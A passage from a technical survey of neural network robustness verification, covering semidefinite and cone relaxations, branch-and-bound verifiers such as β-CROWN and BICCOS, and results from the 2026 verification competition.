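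The bound is tighter if the adversary can move the input only within a disc of radius 0.5 around the centre. The disc's quadratic constraint gives P(x1²) + P(x2²) ≤ s − 0.25. The same calculation then limits x2 + h to at most 1, so the margin bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum. Linear bound propagation gave about −0.007 on this disc.

The matrix also links neurons in the same layer. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the pair used earlier to explain k-ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, h1 + h2 is at most 2, but the triangle relaxation allows 3. If z1 and z2 are the inputs to the two ReLUs, the matrix makes P(z1²) + P(z2²) equal to 2P(x1²) + 2P(x2²), so the sum is at most 4, even though either term alone can reach 4. This shared limit lowers the bound on h1 + h2 from 3 to 1 + √2, about 2.41.

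For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. With l = −1 and u = 0.1, the triangle allows an output of about 0.09 at z = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows about 0.16. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from combining many neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of 1 or −1. When the objective is the sum of the outputs, the triangle bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound then grows at least in proportion to √d.

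### Results on networks with other kinds of training

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the relaxations on 1,000 handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. None of the three networks had been trained on their relaxation. The table gives the error rate under PGD attack and each method's upper bound on the error rate for any attack.

| Network and training | PGD attack | Semidefinite | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
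| One hidden layer, bound on its gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| One hidden layer, triangle bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Three hidden layers, PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

Even on the network trained with the triangle bound, the semidefinite bound was slightly tighter. The triangle bound in the last row is looser than it could have been, because both methods took their pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, and linear programs would have given the triangle tighter pre-activation bounds. On a four-core processor, the semidefinite programs took about 25 minutes per image and the linear programs took about 5 minutes.

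### When the relaxation is exact

If the program's only solution has rank one, that solution comes from a real input and the bound is exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when this happens for the related problem of finding the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

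For one neuron, Zhang fully characterizes when the semidefinite relaxation is exact. Suppose the neuron's input starts at −1 and its output must come within ρ of 1. The relaxation is exact if ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. With ρ = 0.8, for instance, the output has to reach 0.2, so the input must move by at least 1.2, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only about 1.04.

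For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if every target output is positive and both ρ and the distance from the starting point to the target are below limits that depend on the weights. Under these conditions, every neuron must be on in any acceptable solution, so the original problem is already convex. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the harder cases, in which the attacker has to choose which neurons to switch. Ordinary misclassification corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit, and Zhang notes that the relaxation is often loose in that case.

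Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, give a condition for exactness that applies directly to verification. If an input is a local worst case with no ReLU at its kink, the gradient there is large enough, and every pre-activation is far enough from zero relative to the size of the perturbation set, then the input is also the global worst case and the relaxation is exact. The running example does not meet this condition because, at its worst-case inputs away from the corner (1, 1), one of the two input coordinates has no effect on the margin.

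Dvijotham and colleagues argue that the condition is likely to hold for networks trained on adversarial examples, because earlier experiments found that such training makes networks more nearly linear around each example. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that the bounds will be tight for those networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies the exactness of a stronger family of relaxations based on sums of squares, again for one layer.

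Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose for networks with several hidden layers. The inequality h ≤ ½(z + √P(z²)) suggests why. The relaxed outputs of one layer can vary around their means, and this variation carries over to the next layer's weighted sums. P(z²) can then exceed z² by more, so the next layer's outputs can be further from their true values.

Pre-activation bounds limit the variation. If h lies between 0 and u, then P(h²) ≤ uh, just as P(x1²) ≤ x1 for an input. When Raghunathan and colleagues left these constraints out of the intermediate layers, their upper bounds on the error rate rose above 90%.

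### Solving the program layer by layer

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron, so the matrix for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 200 ReLUs has almost a million entries. This is near the limit of general-purpose solvers.

Dvijotham and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by working with the dual. Each neuron has a multiplier for the equation h² = hz, so the Lagrangian contains products of variables. Minimising it is easy if it is convex, which requires the matrix of its quadratic coefficients to be positive semidefinite. This matrix is as large as the original one, but most of its entries are zero because each equation involves only two neighbouring layers. They prove that the large condition is equivalent to a set of smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers, so splitting it does not change the bound.

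The smaller matrices are still too large for big networks, so the next step gives up some tightness. It requires each matrix to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition guarantees positive semidefiniteness and needs only additions, but it excludes some valid matrices. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) is positive semidefinite, but its first row fails the test. Doubling the first variable's scale changes the rows to (4, 4) and (4, 5), which pass. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore optimise the scales as well.

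Their solver is a first-order method, which uses only gradients. Each step takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network. The solver could handle networks about 100 times as large as those that general-purpose semidefinite solvers could handle. But Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that full semidefinite relaxations remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, despite better solvers and faster hardware.

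### Searching over low-rank matrices

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, reduce the number of variables differently, by writing the n-by-n matrix as UUᵀ, where U has n rows and only r columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver does not have to enforce that condition. With n around 1,000 and r = 10, U has about 10,000 entries, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

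Limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex again, so a solver may stop at a local minimum that is too high to be a valid bound. Chiu and Zhang therefore compute the bound from the solver's dual variables. They calculate the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from these variables and, if it is negative, subtract a penalty from the bound. The result is a valid lower bound whether or not the solver found the global minimum. If the penalty is too large, they add a column to U and use the eigenvector to choose the direction in which to continue the search. In their experience, ten columns were always enough, although the theoretical guarantee can require about √n columns.

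They tested the method on the networks that Salman and colleagues had used to measure the single-neuron barrier, which have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, but they used Euclidean perturbations. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method certified, next to the number for which PGD found no error.

| Training and radius | PGD found no error | Low-rank semidefinite | α,β-CROWN | Triangle programs |
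|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| PGD attacks, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| Relaxed bound, 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 316 | 23 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

In these four tests, the low-rank method took 47 to 156 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 8 to 20 seconds for the triangle programs. It left only 12 images undecided at a radius of 1.0 on the network trained on attacks, so a tighter relaxation nearly removed the barrier for this small network.

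These results use pre-activation bounds from the triangle programs. Without them, the method was faster and did only slightly worse on the networks trained on attacks, but it certified just 187 images in the last row of the table. The bounds mattered more in deeper networks. On networks trained on PGD attacks, the version without pre-activation bounds was loose at six hidden layers and looser than the triangle programs at nine. With the same bounds as the triangle programs, the method was much tighter than they were at every depth tested (four, six and nine layers).

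Chiu and Zhang suggest also using their method to compute the pre-activation bounds, which should tighten the result further. But this would require solving the relaxed problem for every hidden neuron, which they consider extremely computationally demanding even for small and medium-sized networks.

### A Euclidean constraint inside linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation can use some of the information in a semidefinite relaxation without solving a semidefinite program. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Euclidean perturbations. Ordinary linear bounds are loose for these perturbations because they must hold on the whole box around the Euclidean ball.

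Suppose n pre-activations can lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and the verifier needs an upper bound on the sum of the ReLU outputs. The true maximum is √n. Each pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so adding the chords gives

Σ h ≤ ½Σ z + ½n.

Over the ball, Σ z is at most √n, so the bound is ½√n + ½n. For 100 neurons this is 55, while the true maximum is 10.

The slopes in this bound are good, and only the constant is too large. A ReLU equals ½z + ½|z|, and the |z| values sum to at most √n over the ball. The constant can therefore be reduced from ½n to ½√n, which makes the bound exact.

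SDP-CROWN finds such constants for any centre and radius. If the pre-activations lie within ρ of a centre ẑ, and c lists the neurons' coefficients in the quantity being bounded, then for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

c·h ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φ_i is the smallest of c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i and 0. The inequality comes from the dual of a small semidefinite program, in which λ is the multiplier for the ball. Since every positive λ gives a valid bound, the verifier can tune λ by gradient ascent together with the slopes from α-CROWN. This adds one number per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n² for a layer of n neurons.

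The main test was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, far too large for a full semidefinite relaxation. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images. Two verifiers that also split the problem into cases certified 5% and 6%. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, in 73 seconds per image.

A much simpler method had already reached 47.5%. It computes an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance, by multiplying the corresponding factors for each layer. It did well here because training had kept this constant small, and the same training helps SDP-CROWN.

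### Keeping the shape after each weight matrix

SDP-CROWN works less well when training has not limited the Lipschitz constant, because it encloses tilted ellipsoids in axis-aligned ones that can be far too wide. Chiu and colleagues (2026) instead describe the pre-activations by what they call an affine image, the set of all values of Wx + b where x lies in an ellipsoid around the previous layer's outputs. This set is exact for the first layer if the perturbation set is an ellipsoid.

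Using the affine image requires the multipliers to satisfy a large semidefinite condition. The original SDP-CROWN guarantees a condition of this kind using only the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most it can stretch any vector, so it doesn't account for differences between directions. The new method instead uses diagonal dominance with adjustable scales. This suits convolutional layers, where two inputs interact only if they appear in the same small window, so most entries of the matrix are zero and a GPU can skip them. The method also optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, which reduces the functional loss.

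The table gives the share of images certified on five networks whose training did not limit the Lipschitz constant. All perturbations are Euclidean.

| Network, training and radius | PGD found no error | Affine-image | Original SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 98% | 69% | 42% | 3% |
| MNIST, attacks, 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 5% |
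| CIFAR-10, attacks, 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, attacks (second network), 32/255 | 53% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for the original. It beat the best earlier method, including verifiers that split into cases, by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. Adding case splitting raised its results to between 42% and 96.5%. On networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, where an aligned ellipsoid already fits well, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points.

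In these five tests, Chiu and colleagues applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. In a separate comparison of average margin bounds, freeing the slopes, adding the affine image and tuning the scales each tightened the bounds further. The advantage over the other methods grew with the radius.

### Requiring products to be nonnegative

The basic semidefinite relaxation allows some products to have impossible signs. In the running example, h and 1 − x1 are both nonnegative, so their product must be too. Yet at the relaxed minimum, the matrix gives h(1 − x1) a value of about −0.073.

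The doubly non-negative relaxation rules this out. It expresses the problem in quantities that are never negative, here x1, x2, 1 − x1, 1 − x2, h and h − z, and requires every product of two of them to be nonnegative. This raises the margin bound from −0.007 to about 0.127, which certifies the prediction.

An exact version restricts P, read as a table of averages, to averages over quantities that are never negative. Such matrices are called completely positive, and *(DNN)²* credits Brown and colleagues with proving in 2022 that using them leaves no relaxation gap. The resulting problem is convex, but even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is the first in a series of increasingly tight approximations to this exact version.

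*(DNN)²*, published in August 2026, combines this relaxation with a two-column version of the low-rank method. In tests on random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, the low-rank solver found the exact minimum in 95% of queries. On wider or deeper networks, the basic semidefinite bounds became progressively looser, while the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The low-rank solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the network's shape.

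A low-rank solution still needs a certificate, because a local minimum does not guarantee a valid bound. Certification is harder here than in Chiu and Zhang's method because the extra constraints allow many sets of dual variables to fit the same solution, and the set that the solver returns may not prove that the solution is optimal even when it is. *(DNN)²* searches for a suitable set by solving another semidefinite program of the same size as the original relaxation, so certifying the bound is no faster than before, although solving for it is much faster.

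The speed test used a toy network with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons each and k outputs, and allowed only one input vector. A standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11, with 121 hidden neurons. The low-rank solver's running time grew much more slowly than the standard solver's. It is still unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

### Small conditions instead of one large matrix

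Another way to reduce the computation is to keep only a few of the products. If a large matrix is positive semidefinite, so is every two-by-two matrix formed from two of its rows and the same two columns. A two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b² ≤ ac. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a large semidefinite one.

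In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October 2026), Maleki, Sadig and colleagues add such constraints to the triangle program for at most 32 products per hidden layer. They choose products mainly by how wide the variables' ranges are and how strongly the neurons affect the margin. Each chosen product also gets four linear inequalities, obtained by multiplying the variables' distances from their limits. They use interval bounds for the remaining products.

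In the running example, the ReLU's equation is P(h²) = P(hx1) − P(hx2). Because h(1 − x1) ≥ 0, the first term on the right is at most h. Because (1 − h)(1 − x2) ≥ 0, the second is at least h + x2 − 1. Subtracting gives

h² ≤ P(h²) ≤ 1 − x2.

So x2 + h is at most x2 + √(1 − x2), which never exceeds 1.25. The margin bound is −0.05, much closer to the semidefinite bound of −0.007 than to the triangle bound of −0.3.

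Tightness fell more on a trained network. The next table gives results for a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at ε = 0.1, where PGD found no error on 90% of the images.

| Method | Images certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Full semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| All three in sequence | 86.15% | 70.61 |

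The method in the last row treats each rival class separately and uses a slower method only if the faster ones fail for that class. It also stops as soon as the semidefinite program fails for any class, since the image then cannot be certified. Speeding up the semidefinite step reduced the time to 45 minutes. The second-order cone method was about 1,000 times faster than the full relaxation here, but this ratio depends partly on the setup, since Raghunathan and colleagues reported about 25 minutes per image for their semidefinite programs.

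Maleki and colleagues also tested convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify, with about 166,000 parameters for MNIST and 417,000 for CIFAR-10. On samples of 200 or 300 images, their method usually certified more images than α,β-CROWN, typically by 1 or 2 percentage points. It took about 43 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN, and 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 120.

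On two MNIST networks trained with ε = 0.1 and tested at ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card because the number of cases grew too large. The second-order cone method finished but certified only 8% and 7% of the images, while PGD found no error on 32% and 34%.

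## Splitting into cases and adding cuts

When a relaxation is too loose to certify a robust prediction, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and relaxes each one separately. Each case has fewer inputs or fewer unstable neurons, so its bound is usually tighter. Branch-and-bound can turn a relaxation into a complete verifier. To reduce the number of cases, the verifier can also add cuts, which are linear inequalities that exclude some of the points that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce.

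### Bounding, splitting and discarding

For a ReLU network, the basic procedure is:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, stop, because the property holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
3. Bound the margin in each case, and discard every case whose bound is positive.
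4. Pick one of the remaining cases and return to step 2.

The property holds if no cases remain. The search also ends if it finds a real input with a negative margin.

In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, and the only unstable neuron has z = x1 − x2. Where x1 ≥ x2, the neuron outputs x1 − x2 and the margin is 1.2 − x1. Where x1 ≤ x2, it outputs 0 and the margin is 1.2 − x2. The minimum margin is 0.2 in both cases, so a single split proves the property and gives the exact minimum.

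The method is complete because every split makes one more neuron stable, so in a network with n ReLUs, a case has no unstable neurons left after at most n splits. Minimising over that case is then a linear program, whose minimum is exact. If the minimum is positive, or if no input satisfies the case's conditions, the verifier discards the case. Otherwise, the minimising point is a real input that violates the property.

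This argument only works if each split removes a nonlinearity entirely. A sigmoid is still curved after a split, so splitting only reduces the error. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, which compares two runs of the same network, splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second. Even after this split, the difference between the two outputs can take a range of values, so the method remains incomplete.

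Each split turns one case into two. If every case needs 20 splits, the verifier has to process 2^20 cases, or more than a million. A tighter relaxation lets the verifier discard cases after fewer splits.

A verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. In the running example, halving the range of x1 gives triangle bounds of about 0.03 for the left half and −0.13 for the right half. Halving x2 in the right half leaves one box with a bound of −0.05, and halving x1 again in that box makes every bound positive. This takes four boxes, compared with two cases for the neuron split.

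Input splitting works best with few inputs, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 boxes. In Ladner and colleagues, the developers of the verifier PyRAT say that it splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Choosing a neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split can greatly change the number of cases. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, the triangle relaxation adds no error at a neuron with a positive weight in the margin. Splitting on that neuron may therefore create two cases, each about as hard as the original.

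To choose which neuron to split, a verifier could try every unstable neuron and compare the resulting bounds, but this would take two bound computations per candidate at every step. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes a well-known shortcut called BaBSR, which scores candidates using the dual objective. This objective has separate terms for each neuron, which show how much that neuron's relaxation contributes to the bound. The verifier has already computed these terms, so the scoring takes almost no extra work.

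In the dual bound J given earlier, an unstable neuron's term is l·max(p_z, 0). This term accounts for the whole gap in the running example. In a deeper network, the score is only an estimate because a split can also change the bounds of other neurons.

### β-CROWN: using the split conditions

Replacing h with z or 0 uses only part of the information from a split. Each case's condition, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, also rules out some inputs, and ignoring it can make the bound worse than before the split.

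The earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons shows why. For x between −1 and 1, the output is always 0, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5. Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron and considers the case where it is off. The output is then −h2, and the second neuron's chord gives the lower bound −0.5x − 0.5. This bound reaches its minimum over the whole interval, −1, at x = 1, but this case contains only inputs with x ≤ 0.

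β-CROWN, introduced in 2021, includes the condition by giving it a multiplier β ≥ 0, as in the dual problem. The expression to minimise becomes

−0.5x − 0.5 + βx.

For every input in this case, βx is zero or negative, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises from −1 to −0.5. If the neuron were on, the verifier would subtract βz instead of adding it.

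In the backward pass, this only adds β to or subtracts β from the coefficient of the split neuron's z. The verifier tunes the β values and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient ascent. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. With the pre-activation bounds held fixed, the best slopes and β values give the same bound as the triangle program with the split conditions added. The verifier doesn't need a linear programming solver, and a GPU can process many cases together.

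One benchmark gives an idea of how much splitting adds. On the 200 CIFAR-100 properties that plain CROWN could not prove, SuperSimple proved none without splitting. In tests reported in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), β-CROWN proved 119. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so hardware may explain some of the difference.

### GCP-CROWN: adding general cuts

A cut can sometimes make a split unnecessary. In the running example, one such cut is h ≤ 1 − x2, from the input-aware hull. Giving it a multiplier λ ≥ 0 changes the expression to

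1.2 − x2 − h + λ(h − 1 + x2).

With λ = 1, everything except the constants cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.2.

GCP-CROWN (2022) lets bound propagation use any linear inequality in the network's variables as a cut. A cut can involve neurons from different layers, as well as the big-M switches δ, which represent how far each neuron is on. Each cut adds one multiplier, which the verifier tunes with the others. Because cuts can link distant layers, the limits on layer-by-layer relaxations don't apply to GCP-CROWN. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* describes GCP-CROWN as a looser version of a relaxation that covers the whole network.

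Useful cuts are hard to find. GCP-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for problems that contain yes-or-no variables. Zhou and colleagues found that these cuts increased the number of properties proved on the oval22 benchmark from 20 with β-CROWN to 25, out of 30.

### BICCOS: learning cuts from proved cases

BICCOS, introduced in 2024, derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Any violation must then have at least one of these neurons in the opposite state, which gives the inequality

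δ1 + δ2 − δ3 ≤ 1.

The proved combination makes the left side 2, and every other combination of zeros and ones satisfies the inequality. The cut also excludes some points where neurons are partly on, such as δ1 = 0.9, δ2 = 0.8 and δ3 = 0.2, where the left side is 1.5.

If these three splits were the only ones leading to the case, the cut would add nothing to the rest of the search, because every other case already has at least one of the three neurons in the opposite state. BICCOS therefore tries to remove splits that were unnecessary for the proof. If neuron 1 being on and neuron 3 being off are enough for the proof, the cut becomes δ1 ≤ δ3, which also applies to cases where neuron 2 is off. Before the main search, BICCOS can run several small searches that split the neurons in different orders to find more cuts.

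The verifier NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a related idea from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of neuron states, it records a logical condition that prevents the search from trying that combination again.

On oval22, BICCOS also proved 25 properties, but it took an average of 32 seconds per proved property, compared with 64 for GCP-CROWN. On the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, it proved only two more than β-CROWN.

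### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the domain

Verifiers usually compute the pre-activation bounds once, before the search, and use them in every case. Recomputing them would take too long, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. But reusing the old bounds can lose information from a split. In the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the case x ≤ 0 also makes the second neuron stable, so the output is exactly 0. β-CROWN still gives a lower bound of −0.5 if it uses the old upper bound of 1 on the second neuron's input. It then has to split on that neuron too, which makes four cases in total.

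Clip-and-Verify updates these bounds by reusing the linear functions that bound propagation produced. If a case requires z ≤ 0, any linear lower bound on z must also be at most 0, which gives a linear constraint on the input. The lower bound on the margin gives another constraint, because the verifier only needs to search where that bound is zero or negative.

The simpler version, relaxed clipping, uses these constraints to shrink the input box. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves the constraint for that input. This takes one short formula per input.

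Relaxed clipping proves the running example without any splits. It follows the same steps as Planet but uses arithmetic instead of linear programs. In the first step, the triangle's lower bound of 0.7 − 0.5(x1 + x2) means any violation must have x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.4. The second step raises this minimum to 0.8. The margin bound on the remaining square is positive, so no violation is possible.

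A box cannot represent a diagonal constraint exactly. After the first step above, a later neuron that computed x1 + x2 would have a lower bound of 0.8 on the clipped box, even though the constraint requires it to be at least 1.4. Complete clipping, the stronger version, uses the constraint directly to bound each neuron. With one constraint, the dual problem has one multiplier, and the verifier can find its best value by sorting the points where the slope of the dual function changes. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time.

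Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with the linear programming solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations. The errors were similar, but clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi. On networks with many unstable neurons, they apply complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores.

The next table shows the effect on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. The benchmarks cover the stability of a drone controller, aircraft collision avoidance, and networks used in databases and video streaming. The relaxed clipping results are for the version that clips each half after a split.

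| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 | 84 |
| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 | 169 |
| Databases and video | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% on the drone benchmark. On the last benchmark, it left slightly fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long, so the extra tightening was not worth the time.

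Clipping mattered more on harder control problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. When the problem was changed to verify a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

The table below shows the percentage of properties each method proved on image classifiers, where the methods split neurons. The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

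| Test | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN + clipping | BICCOS + clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

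Cuts helped more than clipping on the first three tests but less on the two with larger networks. Combining them gave the best result, or tied for it, on every test, but still left up to 18.5% of the CIFAR-100 properties undecided.

### How many cases a tighter relaxation can save

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* compares relaxations by their partition complexity. This is the largest number of final cases that branch-and-bound can produce, over all orders of splitting, before its bounds are guaranteed to be exact.

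With a single-neuron relaxation, the procedure closes a case only when every neuron is stable. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, it can close a case earlier, as soon as the set of possible values is convex after every layer, because the convex hull then adds no false points.

The paper proves that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never has higher partition complexity than a single-neuron one. If every neuron in a case is stable, the network is linear there, so the set of values is convex after every layer, and the stronger relaxation can close the case too. Any search with the stronger relaxation can therefore become a search with the weaker one by splitting its final cases further, which can only add cases.

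A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases exponentially. Consider a network that finds the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by comparing two numbers at a time, using x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) at each step. Splitting on the neuron in the first comparison leaves two problems, each of finding the maximum of d − 1 numbers. With DeepPoly, the search needs 2^(d−1) cases, which is more than a million for 21 inputs. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, it needs only one. In the running example, which has two inputs and a margin of 1.2 minus their maximum, DeepPoly needs two cases and the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs one.

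These counts are for exact bounds, but a certificate requires only a positive bound. If the constant in the running example were 2 instead of 1.2, the triangle bound would be 0.5 and the verifier would not need to split. The theorem also doesn't cover the time spent on each case, and the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is usually slow to compute. It is manageable for the maximum network, where the number of constraints grows only in proportion to d.

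Some branch-and-bound methods already used multi-neuron relaxations before the paper suggested trying them. GCP-CROWN adds cuts involving several neurons during the search, and a 2022 verifier did the same with PRIMA's constraints. The paper overlooks this work when it says that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations for their cases. Multi-neuron constraints take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* generates them for only a few selected neurons.

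### The verification competition in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the main comparison of complete tools. Kaulen and colleagues report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track in 2025. In the latest edition, in 2026, Ladner and colleagues evaluated 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries.

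A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. Every benchmark therefore counts equally, whether it has 12 queries or 1,080.

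| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Queries solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple (no splitting) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN combines most of the methods in this section: β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and splitting for activations other than the ReLU. (Clip-and-Verify is also part of the tool.) For small networks, it can use a mixed-integer programming solver as well. Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and none of its answers in the regular track counted as incorrect.

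α,β-CROWN solved every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The next table shows some of these and some that it found harder.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
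| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Classifiers trained for certification | – | 60 | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, so size does not explain the difficulty. They contain operations that are harder to relax than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the properties that were easy to prove. The designer of the benchmark for classifiers trained for certification also made it hard on purpose. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of its 60 queries within 1,000 seconds, and had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds on another 18. The overall share of 94% therefore depends on which queries people chose to submit and is not an estimate for networks in general.

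Two benchmarks test the search more directly. One encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, following the idea behind the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 queries, so these formulas were not hard enough to cause an exponential blow-up. The other benchmark makes some stable neurons in existing networks unstable without changing what the networks compute. α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties on these networks, and SuperSimple proved 28.

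The competition cannot detect every false proof. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a working counterexample. But if a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof earns full points. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its proofs may be correct, but the designers had already removed most of the properties for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Because of the rescaling, ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, more than two-thirds of all the points α,β-CROWN lost.

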